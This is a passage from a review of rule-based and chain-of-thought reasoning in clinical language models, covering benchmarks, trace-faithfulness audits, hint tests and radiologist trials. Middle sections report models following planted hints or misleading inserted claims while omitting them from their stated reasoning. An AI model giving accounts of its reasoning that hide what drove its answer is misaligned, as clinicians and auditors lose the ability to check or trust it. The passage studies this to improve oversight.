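| Llama 3-70B | 27.3% | 21.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3% | 23.3% | 41.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4 | 32.8% | 26.0% | 54.7% | 58.9% |

Adding the criteria made all three models less accurate when a finding was missing. Once the finding was restored, the criteria helped the two GPT models and made no real difference to Llama 3-70B. Each difference between the flow and the criteria is five notes or fewer, so the evidence is weak. The pattern makes sense, though, because a model that requires every criterion can't confirm a disease when the decisive test is absent from the record, while a doctor may diagnose it from the other findings.

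### Knowing a fact and failing to use it

Criteria can only help a model that lacks the knowledge or fails to apply it. When Jullien and colleagues tested models on clinical premises, the models confirmed the relevant facts when asked directly but rarely applied them otherwise. On average, 87% of a model's repeated answers to the same question agreed, so most of the errors were systematic.

The study had four kinds of question. Models answered correctly a little under half the time when judging whether a trial result showed that a drug worked, and 24% of the time when a doctor's stated diagnosis conflicted with the evidence. They did worst on judging risk (about 9% correct) and on combinations of drug, dose and patient (about 4%), which included the question about the kidney patient taking metformin.

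Some of these scores are probably too low. In one question, the premise reports that 40% of wounds healed after treatment with a cream, with no comparison group, and the model must judge the statement that the cream speeds healing. The label should be "neutral", as it is in the paper's discussion, because the result doesn't show whether the cream speeds healing. But in the template for these questions, the label is "contradiction". If the researchers scored by the template, a model that reasoned properly was marked wrong.

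A written rule would probably help with the metformin question. "Do not give metformin if eGFR is below 30" (eGFR measures kidney function) turns it into a comparison of two numbers. The direct questions, which stated the rule and applied it to the patient, give some support for this, since all the models except the smallest judged nearly every drug question correctly. However, someone had already picked the relevant rule for the models, which may be the hardest part.

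Rules would help less with another premise, in which a 52-year-old man has had a blocked, crusty nose, tiredness and muscle aches for several months. He needs urgent evaluation because these symptoms can indicate a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels. A rule can flag him only if its author anticipated this combination. In a third case, a woman has fever, pain in her side and bacteria in her urine, but her doctor blames a pulled muscle. Diagnostic criteria would identify the infection, but the prompt would also need a rule that test results outweigh a doctor's opinion.

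Jullien and colleagues suggest combining language models with symbolic rules but didn't test any, so these are predictions.

### Would rules make diagnosis more consistent?

Consistency is one of the better arguments for rules. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a study by Hager and colleagues on 2,400 real patient cases, in which models followed guidelines poorly and were sensitive to the order of the information. A rule applied by code would give the same result in any order if the model extracted the same facts.

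Telling a model how to reason may not be enough to achieve this. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One prompt asked directly for a diagnosis, one told the model to argue against its first choice, and one told it to summarise the problem, test each diagnosis and then defend or change it. GPT-5.4 turned each of the 750 reasoning traces into a graph of findings, diagnoses and the links between them.

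The third prompt increased the reasoning that distinguishes one disease from another by about a third, but it did not make a model's reasoning more alike across similar cases. Across all prompts, the average similarity in reasoning was 0.475 for pairs of cases in the same clinical group and 0.472 for pairs in different groups.

The measure may be too crude to detect consistency, though. Some groups were as broad as "pulmonary", and reasoning should differ between patients with different lung diseases. When GPT-5.4 extracted a graph twice from the same trace, the clinical content of the two graphs had a similarity of only 0.43. Patel also doesn't report accuracy for each prompt, so the study can't show whether Savage and colleagues' result still holds for current models.

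### Overlapping criteria and several diseases

Psychiatry is a good test of conflicting rules because its written criteria are detailed and overlap heavily. A patient with both depression and hallucinations might have major depression or schizoaffective disorder. The distinction depends partly on whether the psychotic symptoms have persisted for at least two weeks without depression. If the record omits this, both diagnoses remain possible.

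*MentalBench* (2026) contains 24,750 synthetic cases built from such rules, covering 23 disorders in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Some cases clearly describe a single disorder. Others fit two disorders, and only some of these include the detail that rules one out. For the two-disorder cases, models could choose one or more of four options, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

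| Model | One disorder, complete chart | Two candidates, one ruled out | Two candidates, both still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 74.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 59.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.3% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 92.9% | 9.2% | 52.5% |

The commercial models tended to give one diagnosis even when two fitted, while the open models tended to give both even when the case ruled one out. When asked for only one answer, all the models did well on the cases in the middle column. So they could usually identify the better-fitting diagnosis, but not judge when the evidence was strong enough to drop the other. The scoring in the last column is slightly too strict on the commercial models, since "one or more" permits a single best guess.

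Enforced rules should prevent mistakes like the open models' failure to exclude a disorder. *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis* (Kim and Wang, 2025) proposes having a language model translate diagnostic manuals of more than 1,000 pages into logic rules for a program to apply. Such a program would test exclusions every time it applied the rules.

An ordered list of rules like the one in MedDEx could also repeat the commercial models' mistake, because it would give a patient who meets the criteria for two disorders only one diagnosis. Whoever writes the rules has to allow answers such as "either of these" or "both of these".

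There is little evidence on patients who have several diseases at once, because researchers often exclude them. Every note in DiReCT has a single diagnosis. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026), another psychiatric benchmark, excluded patients with more than one disorder. In MentalBench, the two diagnoses are competing explanations of the same symptoms. Many hospital patients have several conditions, so this is a serious gap in the evidence on both rules and free-form reasoning.

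### Rules that allow for degrees

Rules don't have to give yes-or-no answers. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, GPT-4o extracts the findings from a patient's description and each finding gets a weight between 0 and 1, partly from words such as "mild" and partly from similar past cases. A program then works out how strongly the rules support each disease ($\rho_j$) and multiplies this by how common the disease is ($\pi_j$):

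$$P_j = \frac{\rho_j \, \pi_j}{\sum_k \rho_k \, \pi_k}.$$

Suppose the rules support a common disease with a strength of 0.4 and a rare one with 0.9, and the common disease is nine times as prevalent. Multiplying strength by relative prevalence gives 3.6 and 0.9, and dividing each by their sum gives the common disease 80% and the rare one 20%. For the man with chest heaviness, the system gives stable angina 72%, a cause outside the heart 18% and a heart attack 10%. These figures are best read as a ranking, because $\rho_j$ measures how well the rules match, not how often the disease produces these findings.

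The table shows how often the top-ranked diagnosis was correct.

| Data | Yes-or-no rules | Weighted rules | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short symptom descriptions | 37.4% | 44.8% | 39.0% |
| Patients' questions to online doctors | 32.6% | 42.0% | 48.6% |
| Hospital records | Not reported | 57.2% | 53.3% |

Weighted rules scored 7 to 9 points higher than yes-or-no rules, so treating findings as matters of degree seems to help. GPT-4o still did better on the patients' own questions, and stayed about 3 points ahead after the researchers removed cases their system couldn't handle, including those with diseases missing from its knowledge base. The system could also draw on past cases and disease frequencies, so its lead on the other two sets isn't due to the rules alone. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written rules miss much of the variety among real patients and that their system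 ignores how symptoms develop over time.

Weights don't solve the problem of missing data either. One of the paper's example rules diagnoses stable angina in a patient with chest pain on exertion, a risk factor and no elevated troponin. An unrecorded fact counts as false, as in Gupta and colleagues' cancer rules, so a patient with the chest pain and a risk factor would meet the rule even if nobody had measured their troponin.

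## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A model can write complete and correct steps that had no effect on its answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something and checking what else changes.

### How to test a trace

One way to test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning is to delete a step or alter a number in the trace, have the model continue from the edited version, and see whether the answer changes. If a researcher changes the discharge GCS in the haemorrhage patient's trace from 15 to 11 and the model still answers yes, either the answer didn't depend on that line or the model looked up the score again in the record.

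A researcher can also edit the record or the question and check whether the new trace and the new answer both reflect the edit, or add a hint, such as a sentence claiming that option B is correct. If the model switches to B and gives only medical reasons, the trace omits the hint that changed the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what a faithful trace needs. It should be possible to change the answer by changing a step, the answer should depend on the written steps and not on something else, and the trace should include every important cause of the answer, though not every computation inside the model. They also ask for sound logic, but less strictly, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its errors.

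### An audit of 14 models

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, from August 2026, tests models' written reasoning by editing both the questions and the reasoning, using four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The 14 models tested are 11 open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different disease. In its new trace, the model still discussed acute mountain sickness and again chose acetazolamide. Acetazolamide is probably still the best of the four options, but a doctor who read only the trace would think the question was about the acute form.

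Other edits changed a patient's age or sex, or changed "reports" a symptom to "does not report" it. After each edit, the researchers checked whether the new detail appeared in the model's trace and whether the model's answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edits on the 11 open-weight models. There are no such figures for the closed models because the researchers stored only those models' answers.

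| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% doesn't depend much on how the researchers detected a mention. They got that figure by searching for particular words, and got 74.3% when a language model judged the traces by meaning. The figure varies widely between models, from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, which writes very short traces. It was 50.9% for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

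Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed for 98.5% of them that the edit hadn't clearly made the original answer wrong. Keeping the original answer was therefore usually reasonable, and doesn't by itself show that the traces misrepresent how the model reached it. Evidence for that has to come from what the traces leave out.

A trace that omits an edited detail is not necessarily unfaithful, because a faithful trace has no reason to mention a patient's age if age has no bearing on the answer. The researchers argue that a faithful trace should still reflect the edits because they change the clinical content. This argument is more convincing for a symptom the patient no longer has than for the sex of a patient with a broken wrist. The 72.9% also includes both traces that omit a detail and traces like Llama's that state the old one, and only the latter clearly misdescribe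 the question.

The bottom right cell of the table is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. When an edit changed the answer, the model mentioned the new detail only about 15% of the time (2.9 out of 19.5). In the other cases, the edit apparently affected the answer, but a reader could not have known this from the trace. All 11 models showed this pattern. Some of these changes may be instability, though, because across the whole audit the models changed their answers almost as often after harmless rewording as after clinically meaningful edits.

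The researchers also cut traces in half, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant remark, and then had the model continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. However, the model could still see the question and solve it again, and an irrelevant remark shouldn't change the answer of a model that follows its written reasoning. The typical open-weight model scored only 0.4 points higher without the CoT instruction.

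The audit describes these traces as "decorative", meaning that the answer doesn't depend on them. This is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which also requires the trace to misdescribe what the answer does depend on. A decorative trace can still help a doctor check whether the answer is right.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Many medical exam questions mainly test recall, so written reasoning may appear to contribute less to the answer than it would on other tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. It compared the probes with a language model that could read only the reasoning written so far.

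On general knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it, so the reasoning after that point played little part in reaching the answer. On hard science questions, the probes and the reader improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote. The difference between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B.

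Applying a rule with several conditions to a long record may be more like answering a hard science question than recalling a drug. If so, the written reasoning on these tasks could be more faithful than the audit suggests, but the audit didn't include any such tasks.

Training may also help. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a probe to detect reasoning that continued after a model had settled on its answer, and gave no reward to attempts with a lot of it. The training reduced such reasoning by 11% to 100%, depending on the model and task, without lowering accuracy. None of their four test sets was specifically medical.

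### Hiding the evidence a step cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three larger commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 medical exam questions, the model wrote up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

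The researchers take this as a sign that the models often wrote their reasons after choosing an answer. But the clues in exam questions overlap. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. Without the silver hair, the other findings still suggest the same disease. The hair may have contributed to the answer without being essential, and Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

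The researchers also report that removing a step improved predictions more often than it harmed them. This is misleading because they calculated the rate of improvement only among the 8 to 14 questions each model originally got wrong, and the rate of harm among the 86 to 92 it got right. Overall, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points when they hid the evidence.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

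Adding a hint avoids the problem of overlapping clues because the rest of the question stays the same. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the three models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations for those choices mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

Reasoning models vary widely in how often they acknowledge the hints they use. As Barez and colleagues recount, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Small differences between these rates mean little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

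Models disclose much more in their reasoning traces than in their final answers. A keyword search by Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found a similar gap in medicine. They added either an invented clinical claim or a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct to medical questions. Two open-weight models mentioned the addition in 81% to 98% of their traces, while the visible responses of all three models tested mentioned it 7% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.4, whose full trace OpenAI withholds, chose the wrong option 49% of the time after a bare assertion. In the subset of questions that the researchers checked for disclosure, only 13% of its responses mentioned the assertion.

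Linzmayer and Elhadad then had another language model look for decisions that the added text had corrupted. When told what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's trace, with 5% false alarms. It caught at most 32% from visible responses. A commercial model's rule-by-rule answer is part of its visible response.

Hint tests can also make traces look less faithful than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace is a summary and may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They found that a hint the model never mentions can still change the written steps and, through them, the answer.

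Linzmayer and Elhadad studied 40 traces in which a small model had followed misleading text added to the question without mentioning it. They cut each trace at various points and attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading text. The wrong answer often still came back. It typically became at least 50% likely about a third of the way through the trace when the added text was an invented clinical claim, and about 70% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The written steps in these traces did influence the answer, but a reader couldn't have learned from them that the misleading text had influenced the steps.

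### Scoring the facts in a trace

None of these tests used a written clinical rule. Yu and colleagues compared the traces from CoT and CF-IR, their fact-by-fact prompt for quality indicators, but they measured factual correctness instead. A DeepSeek model extracted the facts from each reference explanation and judged whether the response got each one right. The fact correctness score is the share of facts the response got right, shown here as a percentage.

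| Model | Zero-shot CoT | Zero-shot CF-IR | One-shot CoT | One-shot CF-IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.09 | 76.34 | 69.26 | 90.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.63 | 72.86 | 69.73 | 84.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.25 | 70.87 | 71.32 | 83.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.31 | 67.03 | 66.60 | 77.97 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 65.24 | 71.70 | 69.41 | 83.15 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 57.02 | 64.89 | 68.13 | 78.40 |

With one worked example, CF-IR scored 10 to 21 points higher than CoT. Yu and colleagues also report a "fact faithfulness" score, but it measures whether the facts match the patient's note, not whether they determined the answer.

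The scoring probably favours CF-IR, because its prompt contains a list of facts to fill in and the reference explanations follow the same kind of list. For the haemorrhage patient, the reference lists two GCS values and two missing NIHSS values. A free-form answer that compares only the GCS values, 13 and 15, is correct and sufficient, but it scores only 50% if the judge gives no credit for the two omitted facts.

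Other results support this suspicion. Adding a worked example raised Qwen2.5-72B's fact correctness with CF-IR by 14 points but its accuracy by less than 3, as one would expect if the example mainly taught it to complete the list. Across all 20 models in the study, 17% of answers went wrong because of a misread fact with either one-shot prompt. That share should have been lower with CF-IR if it had made the models so much better at reading the notes.

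A fairer test would score only the facts that a response includes, or prompt the CoT model to fill in the same list after answering. The higher score still has some practical value, because an auditor who wants to see all four facts will find more of them in a CF-IR answer, whether or not the model read the note better.

Averaged over the table's models and prompts, fact correctness was 72.0% and final-answer accuracy was 86.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that models often get facts wrong even when the answer is right. Omissions may account for part of this gap, but the conclusion is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues also found many correct answers with faulty reasoning. Applying a rule can also give the right answer despite a wrong fact. For example, if a model misreads the discharge score of 15 as 14, the patient still counts as improved.

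### Agreement with a guideline's path

MEGA-CDP, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, measures how closely a model's written steps match the path that a guideline prescribes. GPT-5.4 Mini compares every step the model wrote with every step in the reference path and rates each pair from 1 to 5. The researchers average five such ratings and rescale them to run from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same decision). An algorithm called dynamic time warping then matches up the two sequences as well as possible while keeping both in order. The final score is the average mismatch over the $K$ matched pairs:

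$$\text{path cost} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - C_{i_k,j_k}\right),$$

where $C_{i_k,j_k}$ is the rating for the $k$-th pair. A lower cost is better.

Suppose the guideline has three steps and the model writes only the first and last, both perfectly. The algorithm has to match the guideline's middle step with one of the two written steps. If that pair is rated 0.2, the mismatches are 0, 0.8 and 0, and the path cost is 27%.

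The measure matched human preferences on 90% of 200 pairs of paths, the same rate at which the two human judges agreed with each other. All of these pairs came from the conversational version of the benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence that the measure works on the written version.

The models with the most accurate answers didn't always follow the path most closely. GPT-5.4 had the lowest path cost (28.4%) but was only 63.1% accurate, while Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy (75.8%) and a path cost of 41.2%. The difference between thinking and instruct versions of the same model is even more striking. (An instruct version answers without a long reasoning phase.)

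| Model | Accuracy, instruct | Accuracy, thinking | Path cost, instruct | Path cost, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63.0% | 63.0% | 34.3% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.9% | 66.2% | 37.3% | 51.3% |

Chen and colleagues don't explain this gap. A thinking model may solve the case in its built-in reasoning and then write only a short summary, so the numbered steps omit parts of that reasoning. Or the instruct versions may be better at following the prompt, which asks for one criterion per step.

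Another of the benchmark's measures, the share of the guideline's steps that the model reproduced in the right order, fits both explanations. This share was 68% for the instruct version of Qwen3-30B and 47% for the thinking version. Extra steps don't lower it, so the thinking version must have left out steps, changed their order or worded them too loosely to match. Training a model to reason doesn't always have this effect, since HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical reasoning model, had a path cost of only 33.9%.

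A low path cost doesn't show that a trace is faithful. The model has the guideline in its prompt, so it could choose a treatment first, then find the branch that leads to it and copy out the conditions. The path cost would be low even though the path had played no part in the choice. Similarly, a high cost may only mean that the model summarised its reasoning badly.

The conversational version provides firmer evidence about what the model did, because the path consists of the questions the model asked the simulated patient, which it can't rewrite after reaching its answer. Path costs averaged about 27 points higher in this version.

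### What each design guarantees

People often claim, without testing it, that written reasoning makes a system transparent. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, and 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on the reasoning as an account of how the model worked. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, argues that systems in which several models debate a case make reasoning more transparent. Debate gives a doctor more text to read, but researchers still need to test whether that text shows how the system reached its answer.

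The designs in the earlier sections support different claims. Some of these claims need no experiment because they follow from how the program works.

| Design | What determines the final answer | What remains unexplained | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form trace | Unknown | How far the answer depended on the steps | Measured, mostly on exam questions |
| Rule-by-rule trace in one prompt | Unknown, though a reader can check each step | Whether the model used the steps | Argued; the clinical studies didn't test it |
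| Program walks a guideline tree | The logged yes and no answers | Why the model gave each answer | Follows from the program |
| Code applies the rule | The extracted facts | Why the model extracted each value | Follows from the code |

A model that writes a rule-by-rule trace from a single prompt can still fill in the conditions to match an answer it has already chosen, even though the trace looks more trustworthy than a free-form one. Yu and colleagues state that separating facts from rules improves interpretability, but they scored only whether the facts were right, not whether the answer depended on them.

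Telling a model to rely on its written steps doesn't seem to be enough to make its answer depend on them. In the August 2026 audit, the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B to choose only an answer that followed from their steps, and to revise the steps if it didn't. When the researchers cut the trace short, the answer stayed the same in 92.7% of cases for GPT-4o-mini (93.8% without the instruction) and 86.5% for Qwen2.5-14B (the same as without the instruction). These were exam questions without a written rule, so a prompt like CF-IR might do better. A direct test would change one value in the completed fact list and check whether the model's conclusion changes.

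Splitting the work between two calls to the model would give a firmer guarantee. The first call would extract the facts, and the second would receive only those facts and the rule, so the model couldn't base its conclusion on a phrase elsewhere in the note. Yu and colleagues used this arrangement to test how well models apply rules to correct facts, but not to test faithfulness. Young cites work outside medicine by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which splitting a question into subquestions made the reasoning more faithful.

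When a program follows a guideline's decision tree, changing a recorded "no" to a "yes" sends it down the other branch, and no experiment is needed to confirm this. The model's answers to the individual questions are less transparent. If the model answers "yes" when asked about a thunderclap headache and adds a sentence of explanation, that sentence, like any other written reasoning, may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

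Code that applies the rule is fully traceable once the model has extracted the facts. Young describes a similar method by Lyu and colleagues, which translates a question into code before solving it, as faithful "by construction". The method doesn't work, Young notes, for open-ended questions that can't easily be translated into code, and many diagnoses involve questions of this kind.

The extracted facts still need checking. If the model extracts a discharge score of 15, the code can't show whether the model found that number in the discharge note or guessed it from the phrase "fully alert". Requiring a quotation for each value, as CF-IR does, lets an auditor compare the two in a few seconds. The auditor can accept the value if the quotation contains the right score for the right day, even though the quotation may not be what led the model to the number.

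## What clinicians do with the reasoning they are shown

A reasoning trace that makes errors easy to find protects patients only if someone looks for them. A doctor might check every step, skim to the conclusion, or trust the conclusion more because it follows a lot of reasoning. Only experiments with doctors can show which they usually do.

### One hundred and one radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work alone and the others to receive one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The first was a single diagnosis with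 little or no explanation. The second was a list of five diagnoses, most likely first, with a short reason for each. The third was a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. According to LMU University Hospital (2026), where some of the researchers work, these explanations covered imaging features, clinical signs and reasons for excluding other diseases. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

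| Advice shown | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working alone, in points (95% interval) | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

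(The ranges in the last two columns cover cases with sound and faulty explanations, which the paper reports separately. "Followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first one on its list.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations did best, 7.2 points ahead of those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 ahead of those who saw a list. The paper describes neither lead as significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and similar factors.

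Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. That fits the comparison with the list, but not the comparison with the single diagnosis, where radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with and without the reasoning. The step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage over the single-diagnosis group must have come mostly from cases where GPT-4 was right. The step-by-step group followed correct advice a little more often, and received more of it, because GPT-4 was right on one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step. That extra case could account for up to 5 points of the advantage.

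The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. A regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step format. They also ran a separate comparison limited to cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without help, and the explanations had no significant effect. Judging from the percentages, this comparison may include only eight cases. It also leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it is inconclusive.

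The result for lists is more striking. Radiologists shown a list followed a wrong first suggestion at least twice as often as those shown the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. But in three of the seven cases where the list's first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second, so radiologists didn't have to think of it themselves. The cases with wrong first suggestions also differed between groups, and some of the list's mistakes may have been more tempting. A radiologist might have made the same mistake working alone, but it would still be counted here as following bad advice.

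GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so the radiologists would have scored higher by accepting all its suggestions. They also rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful. A hospital that chose a format based on its doctors' ratings might therefore miss a real difference in accuracy.

### Reliance in other studies

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when they can see the evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.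 The review notes a language model's fluent, confident text might make this worse, but none of the studies it found had tested that directly.

A second 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce this over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. This is probably the best argument for showing clinicians a rule-by-rule trace, because comparing a score with a quoted line takes much less effort than judging a paragraph of medical argument.

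The benefit also depends on the reader's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased model responses removed much of the gain, and adding chain-of-thought reasoning did not restore it. This result is less encouraging for written reasoning than the radiology study's.

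Access to a language model doesn't always help physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with a model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Timing may partly explain this. Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. Early advice may also be risky, since a doctor who has no opinion yet has nothing to compare it with. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found signs of over-reliance among physicians who received suggestions while still questioning the patient.

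Two studies followed doctors in real care. In one, the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The physicians probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also be hard to tell apart if they had ignored it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) studied an imaging system that flags blood clots in the lungs without written explanations. Across more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists, the share of flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the system, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. A single-session experiment can't detect either change.

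### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies showed clinicians a rule-by-rule trace. A trial that did may exist, but the claim that clinicians catch more errors with such a trace is currently based on argument rather than trial data.

A good test would have clinicians make decisions that a written rule covers, such as whether to refer a patient with headaches. Every group would see the same answers, wrong on the same cases, so that only the presentation differed:

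1. The answer and the text of the rule.
2. The same, with a free-form trace.
3. The same, with a rule-by-rule trace.
4. The same as group 3, with a quotation from the record for each fact.

All four groups need the text of the rule, so that the comparison doesn't mix content with procedure.

The researchers should also plant faults of known kinds. If the model applied a condition wrongly, the rule-by-rule trace should make the mistake easy to see. A misread score would look normal in group 3, and a clinician could find it only by opening the record. In group 4, a clinician might notice it from the quotation. Clinicians in all four groups would probably miss an outdated threshold. A neat column of satisfied conditions may also make people check less, so the researchers should record how often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, how long they take, and whether they can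 point to the faulty step.

Such a trial would need about 290 decisions per group on cases with wrong advice to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in how often doctors follow that advice. This assumes that all decisions are independent, but some doctors are more trusting than others, so each doctor's decisions would be correlated. With ten such cases per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 550 decisions, or 55 doctors. The step-by-step group in the radiology study made 92 decisions on cases with wrong advice.

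### What an auditor needs

A doctor must decide immediately whether to act on the system's answer. An auditor may need to find out months later why the system gave that answer and whether it would give it again. The invented record below contains what the auditor would need for the haemorrhage patient from the first section.

```
DECISION   Haemorrhage indicator, patient 0417: MET
RULE       Version 3, in force from 12 May 2026
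           (GCS discharge >= GCS admission) OR
           (NIHSS discharge <= NIHSS admission)
MODEL      Name and version, prompt version 7, settings

FACTS
GCS admission     13   "GCS 13 on arrival"
                       Emergency note, 2 June, 09:40
GCS discharge     15   "alert, GCS 15"
                       Discharge note, 11 June, 14:10
NIHSS admission   not recorded (all 14 notes searched)
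NIHSS discharge   not recorded (all 14 notes searched)

BRANCHES
15 >= 13          true
NIHSS comparison  not evaluated, values missing
Either one true   true -> MET

REPEATS    10 readings of the same record
           GCS admission: 13 nine times, 14 once
           Other facts: identical. Result: MET ten times
```

The rule's version matters because small changes in wording alter results. If version 4 replaced "≥" with ">", patients with an unchanged coma score would no longer meet the indicator. Without the version number, an auditor might mistake the difference for a model error.

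Each quotation comes with its source note and time, so the auditor can see whether the "discharge" score dates from the day of discharge. A missing value has no quotation, so the record can only list where the model searched, and the auditor has to look there too.

The branches show that the program never compared the stroke scores, which is different from comparing them and finding that the patient got worse. The branches are a reliable log only when a program, not the model, writes them.

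Repeating the decision tests only the model's reading, since the code always returns the same result for the same facts. One of the ten readings gave an admission score of 14, which made no difference to this patient's result. For a patient who left hospital with a score of 13, the same error would have changed the result from met to not met. Even if all ten readings had agreed, the model could still misread such a record up to about 26% of the time (the upper 95% limit), and lowering that limit to 3% would take 100 matching readings. Agreement also doesn't prove that a reading is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time, as Jullien and colleagues found with clinical premises.

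A hospital could also repeat a decision that came with a free-form trace if it stored the rule and model versions alongside the trace. But someone would then have to compare ten paragraphs that word the same facts differently, whereas a program can instantly compare ten lists of four values.

### What the FDA asks

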